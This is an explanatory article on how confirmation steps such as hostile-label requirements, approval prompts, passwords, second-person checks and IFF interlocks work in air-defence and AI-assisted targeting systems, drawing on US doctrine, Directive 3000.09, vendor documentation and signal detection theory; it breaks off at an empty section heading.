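# Requiring a hostile classification before weapons release: how confirmation steps work and what they prevent

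## From detection to weapon release: the terms and the decisions

In military targeting, a confirmation step is an action that an operator must take, in addition to giving the firing command, before a weapon will fire. In air defence, for example, the operator may have to relabel a target from "unknown" to "hostile" before the system will accept an order to fire.

The case for such steps rests on evidence that friendly fire usually results from misjudgment. *Who Goes There* (1993), a review of incidents by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that in almost all of them people deliberately fired at something they had misjudged, and that very few came from mechanical failure alone. Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The Office thought that 15 to 20 per cent might have been normal in earlier wars, rather than the 2 per cent that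 military writers had long cited.

A confirmation step comes late in the series of actions that ends in an attack, which US forces call the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. By that point, other people and machines have determined much of what the operator believes about the target. Suppose, for example, that a radar near a defended port detects an unexpected aircraft flying towards the port.

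### Following one aircraft

The radar produces only returns. Once a computer program or a human operator judges that a series of returns comes from one object, that object gets a track, which is the record the system keeps of it as it moves. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual of US air defence doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calls a track "a digital representation of an object". From here on, most people in the sequence work with the record and never see the aircraft. If the computer has merged the returns of two aircraft into one track, a weapon later fired on that track may be aimed at either of them.

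Next, somebody has to work out whether the aircraft is friendly or hostile. The joint force commander holds the authority to classify the track, but normally delegates it to the area air defence commander and allows further delegation, usually to the tactical level. Positive identification rests on evidence about the aircraft itself, such as where it took off, what an observer can see, what signals it emits or how it answers an electronic challenge. Procedural identification rests on whether the aircraft follows the airspace rules, in which commanders set routes, altitudes and times for friendly traffic. Commanders presume that an aircraft that follows these rules is friendly, and they may presume that one that breaks them is hostile if nobody has positively identified it. The aircraft approaching the port is off every approved route, which suggests on procedural grounds that it is hostile,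 although nobody yet knows what it is.

The electronic challenge is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator sends a coded question, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken and civil aircraft do not carry the secure military codes. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that most shooters would hesitate to fire on the basis of a missing reply. It described IFF as sorting targets into friends and unknowns, with other methods needed to find the enemies among the unknowns. IFF therefore cannot provide the hostile classification that a confirmation step requires.

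Software can also assign the identity. The Joint Chiefs list the Patriot missile system and ships with the Aegis combat system among those that can do this without a person. They say this can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification when the sky is crowded and changing fast, but it can also lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or accidentally protect an enemy. Crews may also extend the identity of one aircraft to others flying in formation with it, which the doctrine nicknames "guilt by association". This works badly when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy.

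Once the track has an identity, US doctrine splits the decision to attack in two. An officer with commit authority may order a unit to prepare, for example by sending a fighter to intercept the aircraft or telling a missile battery to follow it on radar. Firing requires engagement authority, which a higher commander may retain. The Joint Chiefs treat the engagement decision as separate even when one unit holds both authorities. Authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or above, but commanders delegate authority to engage ballistic missiles to the units that fire, because there is very little time to respond.

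Release follows, and the crew can do little to reverse it. An order to "cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles already in the air continue to the target. The emergency order, "hold fire", also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight if the equipment allows it.

### The identity label and what it permits

A track's identity label is the identity that people or software assign to it. Allied data links, the networks over which ships, aircraft and missile batteries share tracks, commonly use seven labels.

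| Identity label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the track yet |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it, and the evidence does not settle what it is |
| Assumed friend | Its behaviour or origin points to a friend, without proof |
| Friend | The evidence establishes that it belongs to the operator's own side |
| Neutral | It neither supports nor opposes the operator's side |
| Suspect | Its behaviour or origin points to an enemy, without proof |
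| Hostile | It meets the criteria then in force for an enemy that poses a threat |

The labels on the list describe both allegiance and confidence. "Suspect" and "hostile" differ mainly in how certain the identification is, and an operator who moves a track straight from "unknown" to "hostile" skips the label meant for doubtful cases. The joint force commander approves the meaning of each label and can change what "hostile" means during a campaign, as the rules of engagement change. Not everyone sees the same identity information about a track, because data links and displays differ between units. The Joint Chiefs advise planners to consider using fewer labels, to reduce confusion and friendly fire.

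"Hostile" is also confusing because it has another meaning on the radio. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (Air Land Sea Space Application Center, 2025) defines the code words that all the US services use to shorten voice messages. A "bogey" is an unidentified contact. A "bandit" is a contact positively identified as an enemy, but the word "does not imply direction or authority to engage". A "hostile" is an enemy that the crew also has clearance to fire on. The Center warns readers not to confuse this "hostile" with the same word on a data link, where it is an identity label.

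Judging that an aircraft is an enemy is separate from judging whether a unit may fire on it. The aircraft near the port may certainly be an enemy and still be out of range. It may be beyond a border that the rules of engagement forbid firing across, or a senior commander may have withheld engagement authority so that a junior one does not widen a war by accident.

A confirmation step that requires a hostile label can blur the difference between classifying a target as hostile and deciding to fire on it. If crews come to treat the label as permission to fire, an operator who has already decided to fire will change the label to release the weapon. The step then records that decision without testing the belief that the target is hostile.

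The weapons control status determines what a label allows. The area air defence commander declares this status for a given area and time. Under "weapons hold", the strictest, units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority. Under "weapons tight", which the Joint Chiefs describe as the normal status, they may fire only on targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire on anything not positively identified as friendly. The rules of engagement still apply under all three.

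The crew may fire on the aircraft near the port while it is still labelled "unknown" if they are under "free", but under "tight" they must wait until someone with the authority to do so changes the label to "hostile". Software that requires a hostile label before release therefore enforces a written rule that crews already follow. The rule is older than AI in weapons, as air defence units worked under "hold", "tight" and "free" during the Cold War. However, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally shoot it down under "tight" as well as "free", whether the missile is friendly or hostile. Anyone who turns the rule into software has to decide how to handle that exception.

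### Who acts, the person or the system

The governing US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes its definitions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. This class includes systems that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

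*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of target selection and activation. A human chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon before activating it, while an autonomous weapon chooses its own target after a human activates it.

Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a person to approve each shot, despite a common belief that it does. The directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, and its drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when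 more threats arrive than a person can follow. In that case, the human judgement is the decision to switch modes.

For confirmation steps, the more important distinction is what happens if the operator does nothing. Under consent control, the system proposes an attack, which goes ahead only if a person approves it. Under veto control, the system attacks unless a person stops it in time. Air defence used both arrangements between headquarters and batteries before anyone applied them to software. Under what the Joint Chiefs call centralised control, a battery needs a higher echelon's permission to engage each track. Under decentralised control, the higher echelon monitors the battery and intervenes only by exception. Centralised control is intended to make attacks on friendly aircraft less likely, and decentralised control to make a unit more likely to engage a hostile aircraft as soon as it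 comes within range.

A distracted or overloaded operator can let an attacker through under consent control, which requires approval for each target, or let a mistaken attack proceed under veto control, which does not. A confirmation step fits naturally into consent control because the operator already has to act. Under veto control, the step can only be added to an earlier action, such as switching on the automatic mode.

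Sari argues that target selection is a gradual narrowing of candidates rather than a single choice, and that even a fully autonomous weapon matches what its sensors detect against a target profile that people wrote beforehand. The judgement "hostile" may therefore come from an operator at a console or from a rule that somebody approved months earlier, which makes it harder to separate human decisions from machine ones.

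### Kinds of error

Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip is doing something other than what one intended, as when an operator means to select the track of an incoming missile but selects the friendly jet displayed beside it. A mistake is doing what one intended because of a false belief. In 1988, for example, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes took an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and deliberately fired on it, killing all 290 people aboard.

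The historical record suggests that mistakes are the larger problem, though nobody seems to have counted the two separately. The Office of Technology Assessment described the usual cause as decisions that were deliberate but mistaken. Not all of these mistakes involve misreading the target. The Office reproduced a US Army tally of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which attributed 45 per cent to poor coordination, 26 per cent to misidentified targets, 19 per cent to inexperience and 10 per cent to unknown factors. Many of those errors began with units in the wrong place or uninformed about each other, well before anyone judged a target. These were ground battles, so the shares may not carry over to air defence.

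Errors also differ by outcome. A false engagement is an attack on a friendly, civilian or otherwise wrong target. A missed threat is a real attacker that the defenders engage too late or not at all. The slip in the example above can cause both at once if the defenders hit the friendly jet while the missile flies on.

Which of the two outcomes does more harm depends on what the crew is defending, and forces set their default assumption about unknown aircraft accordingly. The Office contrasted fighters guarding an aircraft carrier with fighters covering a wide front. A single attacker that gets through can disable a carrier, so in wartime the Navy presumed an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat. Over a wide area with several layers of defence, an attacker missed by one layer meets the next, so crews presumed an unknown might be friendly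 until they had positive evidence against it. The Joint Chiefs likewise accept that in a mass raid a commander may have to rely on weaker identification, at a higher risk of friendly fire, to stop every attacker.

Fear also affects how certain a shooter needs to be before firing. According to the Office, a shooter who feels safe waits until nearly certain that the target is an enemy, while one who feels in immediate danger fires unless nearly certain that it is not. Air defence training supported this. The crews of the shortest-range guns, who can engage a jet only when it is very close, made the most identification errors. After an attack by "hostile" aircraft in an exercise, a crew was also much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

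Precautions therefore cause some threats to be missed. The Office sketched a curve in which, as measures against friendly fire grow stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, and beyond some point total losses rise again. The curve has no numbers, and finding the turning point for any real weapon requires evidence.

An added step seems most likely to catch a slip, because an operator who has to label a track gets another chance to notice that it is the wrong one. A mistake is harder to catch, since someone who believes that an airliner is a fighter will label it hostile. The Office held that an attack sequence can break at any link, but only if correct information about the target reaches the shooter. Relabelling a track adds no information unless it sends the operator back to the evidence. The step also takes time, which can lead to a missed threat instead of a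 false engagement. If software or another officer has already supplied the label, the step may only move the error to whoever or whatever assigned it.

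## How confirmation steps are built into weapons systems

Depending on the system, a confirmation step may require the operator to approve an attack that software has proposed, change a track's identity label, unlock the weapon with a separate action, or obtain a second person's agreement. The check can also be automated with an interlock that prevents firing at an aircraft that answers an IFF challenge. Armed forces and manufacturers publish little about these designs, and most of the public evidence comes from developers' documentation, press demonstrations and officials' remarks.

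### Approving a prompt

In the simplest design, software displays a proposed attack and waits for a click. In November 2024 Anduril, a US maker of drones and missiles, demonstrated its Lattice software, which combines data from many sensors into one shared picture. *We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril’s vision for war* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) describes the exercise. A truck drove towards a base, and a camera tower marked it as a possible threat. Lattice displayed a prompt to send a surveillance drone, and the operator clicked to accept. Someone then got out of the truck and launched a drone. Lattice labelled this drone a threat and displayed a second prompt, for an attack drone, which flew out and locked on to its target by itself. One more click would have ordered it to ram the target, but the demonstration stopped there because Anduril is not allowed to bring down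 drones at that site.

The operator had several chances to refuse, but Lattice had labelled the drone a threat before the operator made any decision, and the reporter describes no point at which the operator had to check that label. Nobody made the final click, so the demonstration did not show whether Lattice would have required anything more before an interception.

A prompt can catch an attack that nobody intended, such as one that software would otherwise start by itself. It can also catch a slip, if it shows the target clearly enough for the operator to notice that it is the wrong one. It does less against a mistake, because the proposal already contains the software's assessment of the target. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, says that an operator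 who presses a button by reflex to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". On that view, the value of a prompt depends on how much the operator thinks before answering it. The same paper argues that automation can improve judgement by taking over basic tasks and leaving the operator more time to understand the situation.

Palantir, the data company behind the US military's Maven targeting software, has moved the confirmation prompt onto a handheld device. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes trials in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. A Palantir representative also described the software sending a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire control computer, after which the pilot only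 had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

In the second example, the pilot confirms by giving the firing command, so confirmation adds no step. Any separate check has to come earlier, from whoever approved the target, and depends on how much of the evidence that person received. Palantir's UK defence lead told Rozouvan that a human remains in the loop, but that the armed forces can decide, within legal limits, how far to automate targeting. Each customer therefore has some choice over how many approvals to require, and two forces that use the same software may have different safeguards.

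### Consent from the cockpit

The US Air Force plans to use prompts or something close to them for its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'*, written around the start of 2023, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel imagined a pilot going through potential targets and telling the drone "live, live, die". He promised that a person would consent before any weapon left the aircraft. The Air Force had not yet chosen the interface, but Major General Scott Jobe expected "some sort of designation on a screen or a button". He thought that pilots might also have to approve some non-missile attacks, such as electronic ones.

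Kunkel's phrase describes a more demanding step than a single approval. The pilot must judge each candidate, including which ones to spare, and comparing neighbouring tracks could reveal a mistake that the pilot would miss when answering a yes-or-no prompt about one track. The step would do little to catch a mistake if the labels on all three tracks came from the same faulty source. It would also take longer with more tracks.

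When officials describe a human as "on the loop", it is hard to tell whether the weapon would fire if the pilot did nothing, which is what matters for a confirmation step. The phrase usually refers to veto control, but Jobe used it while describing a pilot who picks a track and orders the drone to engage it, which is consent control. *Compliance by Design I* (2026), Gerald Mako's legal commentary for the Lieber Institute, applies the phrase to Lattice on the YFQ-44A Fury, Anduril's version of the drone. Yet Mako writes that the software only proposes actions and does not authorise or carry out lethal force on its own.

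The YFQ-44A fired a live missile in a test in California in July 2026. The OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that the drone located and targeted a "digital threat" by itself and launched an AIM-120 missile under human supervision, with the firing decision under human control. The summary does not describe what the supervisor did. They may have chosen the track, approved a proposal or held a veto, so the test does not confirm that "live, live, die" became a working design. Because the threat was digital, the test also did not require anyone to recognise and spare a friendly aircraft or airliner.

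The confirmation step may also depend on which software is flying the aircraft. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A switched in mid-flight between Lattice and Hivemind, a rival program from Shield AI. According to the Lieber Institute, both programs leave it to a human to authorise lethal force. But if their prompts or controls differ, a pilot's habit from one could cause a slip on the other.

### Pressure to remove clicks

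Designers have a strong reason to keep confirmation steps short. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) examines interfaces for defending sites such as airports and military bases against small drones, where operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect a drone, classify it and respond. The paper lists "excessive verification steps" during ambiguous alerts among the causes of delay, and recommends workflows with as few clicks as possible.

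Doroftei and colleagues, who do not recommend dropping the check, want a single action on a track to point a camera at it and open the sensor data. They also propose an "evidence bundle" that puts the latest image, the recent movement and any radio identification in one place. A confirmation step could use the same idea by having the action that changes a label also bring up the evidence. The operator would then see the evidence when deciding, which is the best chance of catching a mistake.

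Doroftei and colleagues propose six indicators of a good interface, including how long an operator takes to acknowledge an alert and to verify a target. None measures how often operators confirm the wrong target. A design team that worked only to those indicators could remove a useful check and record the faster times as an improvement.

### Changing the identity label

An operator who must label a track hostile before attacking it has to make a claim about the target, which other people can see and dispute. A confirmation prompt requires only approval of the attack. The label requirement can stop an attack on a track that nobody has evaluated. It can also catch a slip, such as opening the wrong track, if the operator notices an unexpected route or a friendly IFF reply. It does not catch a mistaken judgment about the target unless the operator goes back to the evidence.

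The most detailed public description of such a label change comes from Anduril's developer documentation. Lattice stores a track's identity label in a field called "disposition", which a person does not have to fill in. According to Anduril's *Publish entities to Lattice*, in most cases the asset that publishes the track, such as a sensor tower, assesses and updates the disposition, and the label may change from suspicious to hostile as more information arrives.

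Someone who did not publish a track can change its label with an override. In an example from Anduril's *Override entity components*, a surveillance tower publishes a track as unknown. An operator following standard procedures judges the track to be suspect and overrides the label in the Lattice display. The documentation allows "a user or service" to set an override, so software can change labels too.

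Suppose the unexpected aircraft approaching the defended port is an airliner that has strayed off its route. The radar reports it as unknown, but an operator mistakes it for an attacker and overrides the label to "hostile". Several properties of the override determine how far the mistake spreads and how easily someone can correct it.

According to Anduril, whoever sets an override claims to be sure that the new value is true. That fits poorly with the company's own example, which uses "suspect", a label for doubtful cases. The sample code sends the new value and details of its source, but no level of confidence or reason for the change. A colleague who sees the airliner labelled "hostile" might therefore be unable to tell a well-founded judgement from a hurried guess. Lattice's documentation describes no test of whether the operator's certainty is justified.

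An override leaves the original sensor value intact at its source, which makes the change easier to undo later. But each node (a computer in the network) reapplies the override whenever the track updates. The display will still show "hostile" even if the radar software later classifies the aircraft as neutral and that result reaches the network. Because the aircraft's position keeps updating, the old label may also look current. The mistake lasts until a person or a service changes the override.

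When one crew overrides a label, the change spreads to every node. This saves other crews from repeating the work when the new label is right. When it is wrong, a missile battery elsewhere receives a "hostile" label for an aircraft its own crew has never examined, and that crew may mistake the label for independent confirmation. If the battery's weapons required a hostile label before release, the shared label would meet that requirement without any action by the battery's operator, so one person's mistake would satisfy the confirmation step for every crew. Requiring each firing crew to set the label itself would avoid this, but would lose the time that sharing was supposed to save.

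The nodes do not all update at once. Anduril describes the network as "eventually consistent", so the copies of the data will agree in the end but may differ for a while. During that time, one crew could see an aircraft marked hostile while another sees the same aircraft marked unknown.

If two nodes override the same field at the same time, Lattice keeps the later change. If one operator recognises the airliner and sets "neutral" just as another sets "hostile", the order of the two changes decides which label remains. The documentation describes no preference for the more senior officer, the better evidence or the more cautious label. A different design could block firing until somebody resolved the disagreement. That would protect the airliner, but it would also allow one mistaken operator to delay a justified shot at a real attacker.

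Lattice records the source of each override, such as a user's email address or another system's identifier, but keeps only the most recent source for each field. If one operator sets a track to "hostile", a second changes it to "suspect" and a third changes it back, the track will show only the third operator. An officer deciding whether to fire would not learn from the track that a colleague had objected, and investigators would need other logs to reconstruct the dispute. By contrast, Doroftei and colleagues recommend that counter-drone systems record who did what, when and where for every operator action.

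No public source appears to show that Lattice, or any other fielded system, blocks firing until a person labels the target "hostile". Neither of Anduril's pages describes firing as conditional on a track's label. In the MIT Technology Review account, the operator answered prompts after Lattice had already labelled the target, and Mako's commentary describes human approval without mentioning a required label. Such an interlock may exist in classified software or in a version built for one customer. So far, the public evidence supports only the written rule, as in "weapons tight", that crews should not fire until somebody has identified the target as hostile.

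### Unlocking the weapon

A separate confirmation step unlocks the weapon itself. According to press reports, the operator of the Super aEgis II, an automated gun turret made in South Korea, must enter a password before the gun can fire. This protects against unauthorised use and accidental firing commands. It could also stop a software fault from firing the gun, if the software cannot bypass the lock.

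An operator would type the same password for an approaching soldier as for a farmer, so the step gives no reason to reconsider which of them is on the screen. It is therefore weak protection against mistakes and against the slip of selecting the wrong track. Its effect also depends on how long the gun stays unlocked. Requiring the password for every shot would at least interrupt the operator each time. If it were entered only at the start of a watch, it would work more like choosing an automatic mode on Phalanx or Patriot, where people decide before they know which targets will appear.

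Typing a password under attack is slower than pressing a switch, and a typing mistake could make the operator miss a threat. A guarded switch would protect similarly against accidental presses, but not against an intruder. The choice depends on whether the weapon's owner fears unauthorised use more than delay.

### Obtaining a second person's agreement

A second person can catch both slips and mistakes, but only by seeing something the first person missed. A colleague with a separate display may notice that the first operator has selected the wrong track. To notice that the operator has mistaken an airliner for a fighter, the colleague needs access to the underlying evidence, not just a screen that shows the label "hostile". Similarly, if someone on the ground approved a target and a pilot released the weapon, two people would be involved, but a pilot who received only a location and an instruction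 would have little basis for refusing.

A second person can control an attack either by having to act before it can proceed or by having the power to cancel it. Where two people must both act, the attack doesn't happen if either does nothing. US Navy strike groups instead use command by negation, in which the group's commander watches the battle and can cancel any subordinate's action. A subordinate's attack proceeds unless the commander cancels it, so the commander can prevent a mistaken engagement only by noticing the error and speaking in time.

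Newer systems are moving away from this safeguard because they are sold partly on needing fewer people. MIT Technology Review wrote that "one person with a mouse" could have run Anduril's whole counter-drone exercise, and Mako says Lattice lets a single operator direct a team of uncrewed systems. An armed force could still require a second person to approve each shot, but that person would have to be available whenever a threat appeared, which would reduce the saving in staff.

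### Automatic interlocks

An automatic interlock blocks firing without relying on anyone to notice an error. The best-known candidate is on ships with the Aegis combat system. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that the ship automatically sends a secure military IFF challenge, known as Mode 5, before any missile shot. According to Eyer, the missile system will not let the crew fire on a target that has given a valid reply.

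Eyer's experience makes the claim credible, but it is one person's account. The essay, a commentary on how the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US fighter in 2024, relies partly on unnamed sources. No public official document appears to confirm how the interlock works or whether a crew can override it.

If the interlock works as Eyer describes, it could stop both an operator who selected a friendly jet by accident and one who firmly believed the jet was an enemy missile. The second operator could get past a step that only requires changing the jet's label, but the interlock relies on the jet's transponder reply, which the operator's belief does not affect. The interlock protects only aircraft that carry the secure military codes. Airliners do not carry them, so it would not have stopped the Vincennes from firing on one.

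Identification friend or foe (IFF) depends on the aircraft's reply arriving. A friendly aircraft would be unprotected if its transponder were damaged, or if a fault kept the reply from reaching the part of the system that controls firing. Eyer writes that IFF messages stuck in the ship's software contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown.

When information is missing, an IFF interlock leaves the weapon free to fire, because it blocks only targets that have given a friendly reply. This risks a false engagement. An interlock that required a hostile label would instead keep the weapon blocked, at the risk of missing a threat. A designer could require both a hostile label and the absence of a friendly reply, which would close some of the gaps in each interlock. The combination would still allow fire on an airliner that somebody had labelled "hostile", and it would delay every justified shot until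 the target was labelled.

Other interlocks limit where or how a machine may act. The United States' 2018 paper gives the example of an autonomous weapon programmed to operate only within set geographic boundaries, such as those of an enemy headquarters. Such a boundary can prevent an attack in the wrong place, but it does not identify what is inside the permitted area. Shield AI's Hivemind has independent safety monitors that keep the software's behaviour within preset limits. The United States also cites an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft when a collision with the ground is imminent and returns it to the pilot afterwards, arguing that taking control away from a person can sometimes carry out that person's intentions better. The argument works well for ground collisions, since pilots almost never intend one. Deciding whether a target is hostile is harder to automate, because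 the crew is often still using its sensors to establish the correct answer.

### What US rules require

None of the US rules described here requires a specific confirmation step. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. The interfaces must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. A one-click prompt, a password, or a required change of label could each meet these requirements.

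The directive's closest equivalent to a confirmation step is a rule for attacks that depart from the plan. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. In its 2018 paper, the United States explains why this may matter even for a correctly identified target: the two sides might agree a ceasefire between the authorisation and the strike. The rule requires no further input for a weapon that stays within its limits, so a false engagement could still go ahead if the target was wrong from the start.

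The directive also does not specify who must supply the identity label. It allows the software of a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones and determine when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. An operator could therefore select a target that software had already labelled "hostile" without having to establish the label independently.

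The directive requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, they must verify that people have shown in practice that they can exercise appropriate judgement with the system's interface and training. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles and other objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

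Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2023 revision widened one of these exemptions. The old text required people to be present with a supervised defensive weapon at a fixed site, where they could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The new text exempts networked defences whose operators are elsewhere. Those operators depend more on the interface and the communications link to stop a mistaken attack. Scharre also notes that the directive once required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons functioned as expected, and now requires them to "provide sufficient confidence".

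The text may have changed again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. As part of a wider policy of adopting AI faster, it called for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it did not call for any particular confirmation step. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and there is no public confirmation that the department has since issued one.

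In June, the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision of weapons with autonomous functions, a means to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that allows manual control (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A human veto could satisfy these requirements without any approval before each shot.

The draft would also require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and create a central record of failures and near misses. These provisions could matter more for confirmation steps than the supervision requirement, because the records might show how often a step stopped a false engagement. Recording only the last person to change a label might also no longer be enough. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Neither version was law when Liang wrote in the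 summer.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes three ways of exercising control that have emerged from the debate: limiting the weapon itself, for example by restricting its types of target; limiting where people may use it; and keeping people interacting with it during use. A confirmation step would belong to the third.

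States have never agreed that human approval at the moment of attack is always necessary. Under the guiding principles they adopted by consensus in 2019, human-machine interaction "may take various forms" and may happen at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could argue that it had met the principle through careful programming and testing, without any such approval. Puscas adds that an interface gives effective control only if it is usable and its operators are adequately trained, and a rule requiring an extra click would not by itself ensure either.

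In its 2018 paper, the United States opposed detailed standards for interfaces, arguing that technology might make them obsolete soon after states adopted them. It preferred that each state review its own weapons. The objection has some merit, because a rule written for a console and a mouse might make little sense for a pilot directing several drones by voice. But a standard could specify the result instead of the control. For example, it could prohibit anyone from releasing a weapon until a named person has examined current evidence about the target's identity. That rule would apply whether the operator used a button, a tablet or a spoken command.

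Puscas found broad agreement in 2022 that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, no matter how much the weapons can do by themselves, although the meaning of human control has been among the most contentious topics in the talks. Neither that agreement nor the 2019 principle on human-machine interaction requires an operator to take a specific step before a weapon fires.

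## What theory predicts: stricter judgement, repeated checks and responsibility

The rules let designers choose the confirmation step, so they need a way to predict how a step will affect an operator's judgement. Signal detection theory, which began in radar research and later spread to psychology, offers one. It describes decisions under uncertainty with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates hostile tracks from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence a person demands before treating a track as hostile. The theory covers mistakes in judgement but not slips, in which an operator does something they didn't intend.

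### Stricter thresholds and better evidence

Suppose operators assess 1,000 tracks, 50 of them hostile and 950 harmless, and the evidence about each track adds up to a single score. Harmless tracks score 0 on average and hostile tracks score 2. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here it equals 2. Some harmless tracks will score higher than some hostile ones, so any threshold for calling a track hostile will produce errors.

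| Average score of hostile tracks | Threshold for firing | Threats engaged | Threats missed | Harmless tracks attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 42 | 8 | 151 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 42 | 8 | 22 |

A confirmation step that makes operators more cautious without giving them new information in effect raises the threshold for firing. Raising it from 1 to 2 prevents about 129 false engagements and adds 17 missed threats. This reduces total harm unless a missed threat does more than about seven and a half times as much harm as a false engagement. A pause that doesn't change the threshold only delays the shots.

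The best threshold depends on how common threats are and what each error costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula, which for this example amounts to:

best threshold = (harmless tracks ÷ hostile tracks) × (cost of a false engagement ÷ cost of a missed threat)

The result is a ratio of likelihoods. An operator should fire only if the evidence is at least that many times more likely to come from a hostile track than from a harmless one. With 950 harmless tracks and 50 hostile ones, the first term is 19. If both errors are equally bad, the operator should wait for evidence 19 times more likely to come from a threat, which corresponds to a score of about 2.5. If missing a threat is 19 times as bad as firing on a harmless track, as a crew guarding an aircraft carrier might reasonably believe, the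 ratio falls to 1 and the right score is 1. A step that makes every crew stricter would help crews that had been firing too readily but harm those whose threshold already suited what they were defending.

New evidence can avoid this trade-off. If it moves the average hostile score from 2 to 3, operators with a threshold of 2 engage 42 threats and attack 22 harmless tracks. Compared with the original evidence and a threshold of 1, they engage as many threats and attack 129 fewer harmless tracks. But this takes very good evidence. When two pieces of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up, so raising d′ from 2 to 3 requires new evidence with a d′ of about 2.2, slightly better than everything the operators had before. A weaker source with a d′ of 1 would raise the number of threats engaged at a threshold of 2 only from 25 to 30, but it would do so without adding false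 engagements, which changing the threshold alone could not do.

A confirmation step that brings up a camera image or a fresh IFF result can give the operator new evidence about the target, which a password or an "are you sure?" prompt cannot.

### Two checks in a row

Many confirmation steps add a second judgement about the same track. Suppose a first check wrongly labels 100 of 1,000 harmless tracks as hostile, and the crew can fire only if a second check agrees. If the second check is independent and also mislabels 10 per cent of harmless tracks, it confirms 10 of those 100 errors. If it confirms four in five of the first check's errors, 80 remain. If the second person just reads the first label and agrees with it, all 100 remain.

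Testing the second check alone would not show whether it is independent of the first. A check that passes 80 of the first check's 100 errors and wrongly flags 20 of the other 900 harmless tracks has an error rate of 10 per cent, the same as the independent check. Designers have to test the two together and count the errors they share. Adding more checks helps much less than making them independent. If each passes four in five of the errors that reach it, ten more checks would still leave about 11 of the original 100 errors. More would probably remain in practice, because errors that survive several checks are likely to be the most convincing ones.

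Independent checks also stop some justified shots. If each check recognises 90 of 100 hostile tracks and their errors are independent, both will recognise only 81 on average. In this example, the second check prevents 90 false engagements and adds 9 missed threats. A second check that always copies the first changes no decisions, so it adds no missed threats but also prevents no false engagements.

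Two people can easily make the same error if they are looking at the same merged radar track or have heard the same warning that an attack was coming. On a network such as Lattice, the second crew may see the first crew's "hostile" label before anything else. A second look may still correct the mistake of an operator who misread an altitude or briefly lost concentration. It helps much less when the evidence itself is misleading, as when an airliner has strayed off its route and is flying towards a defended port.

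### The cost of seconds

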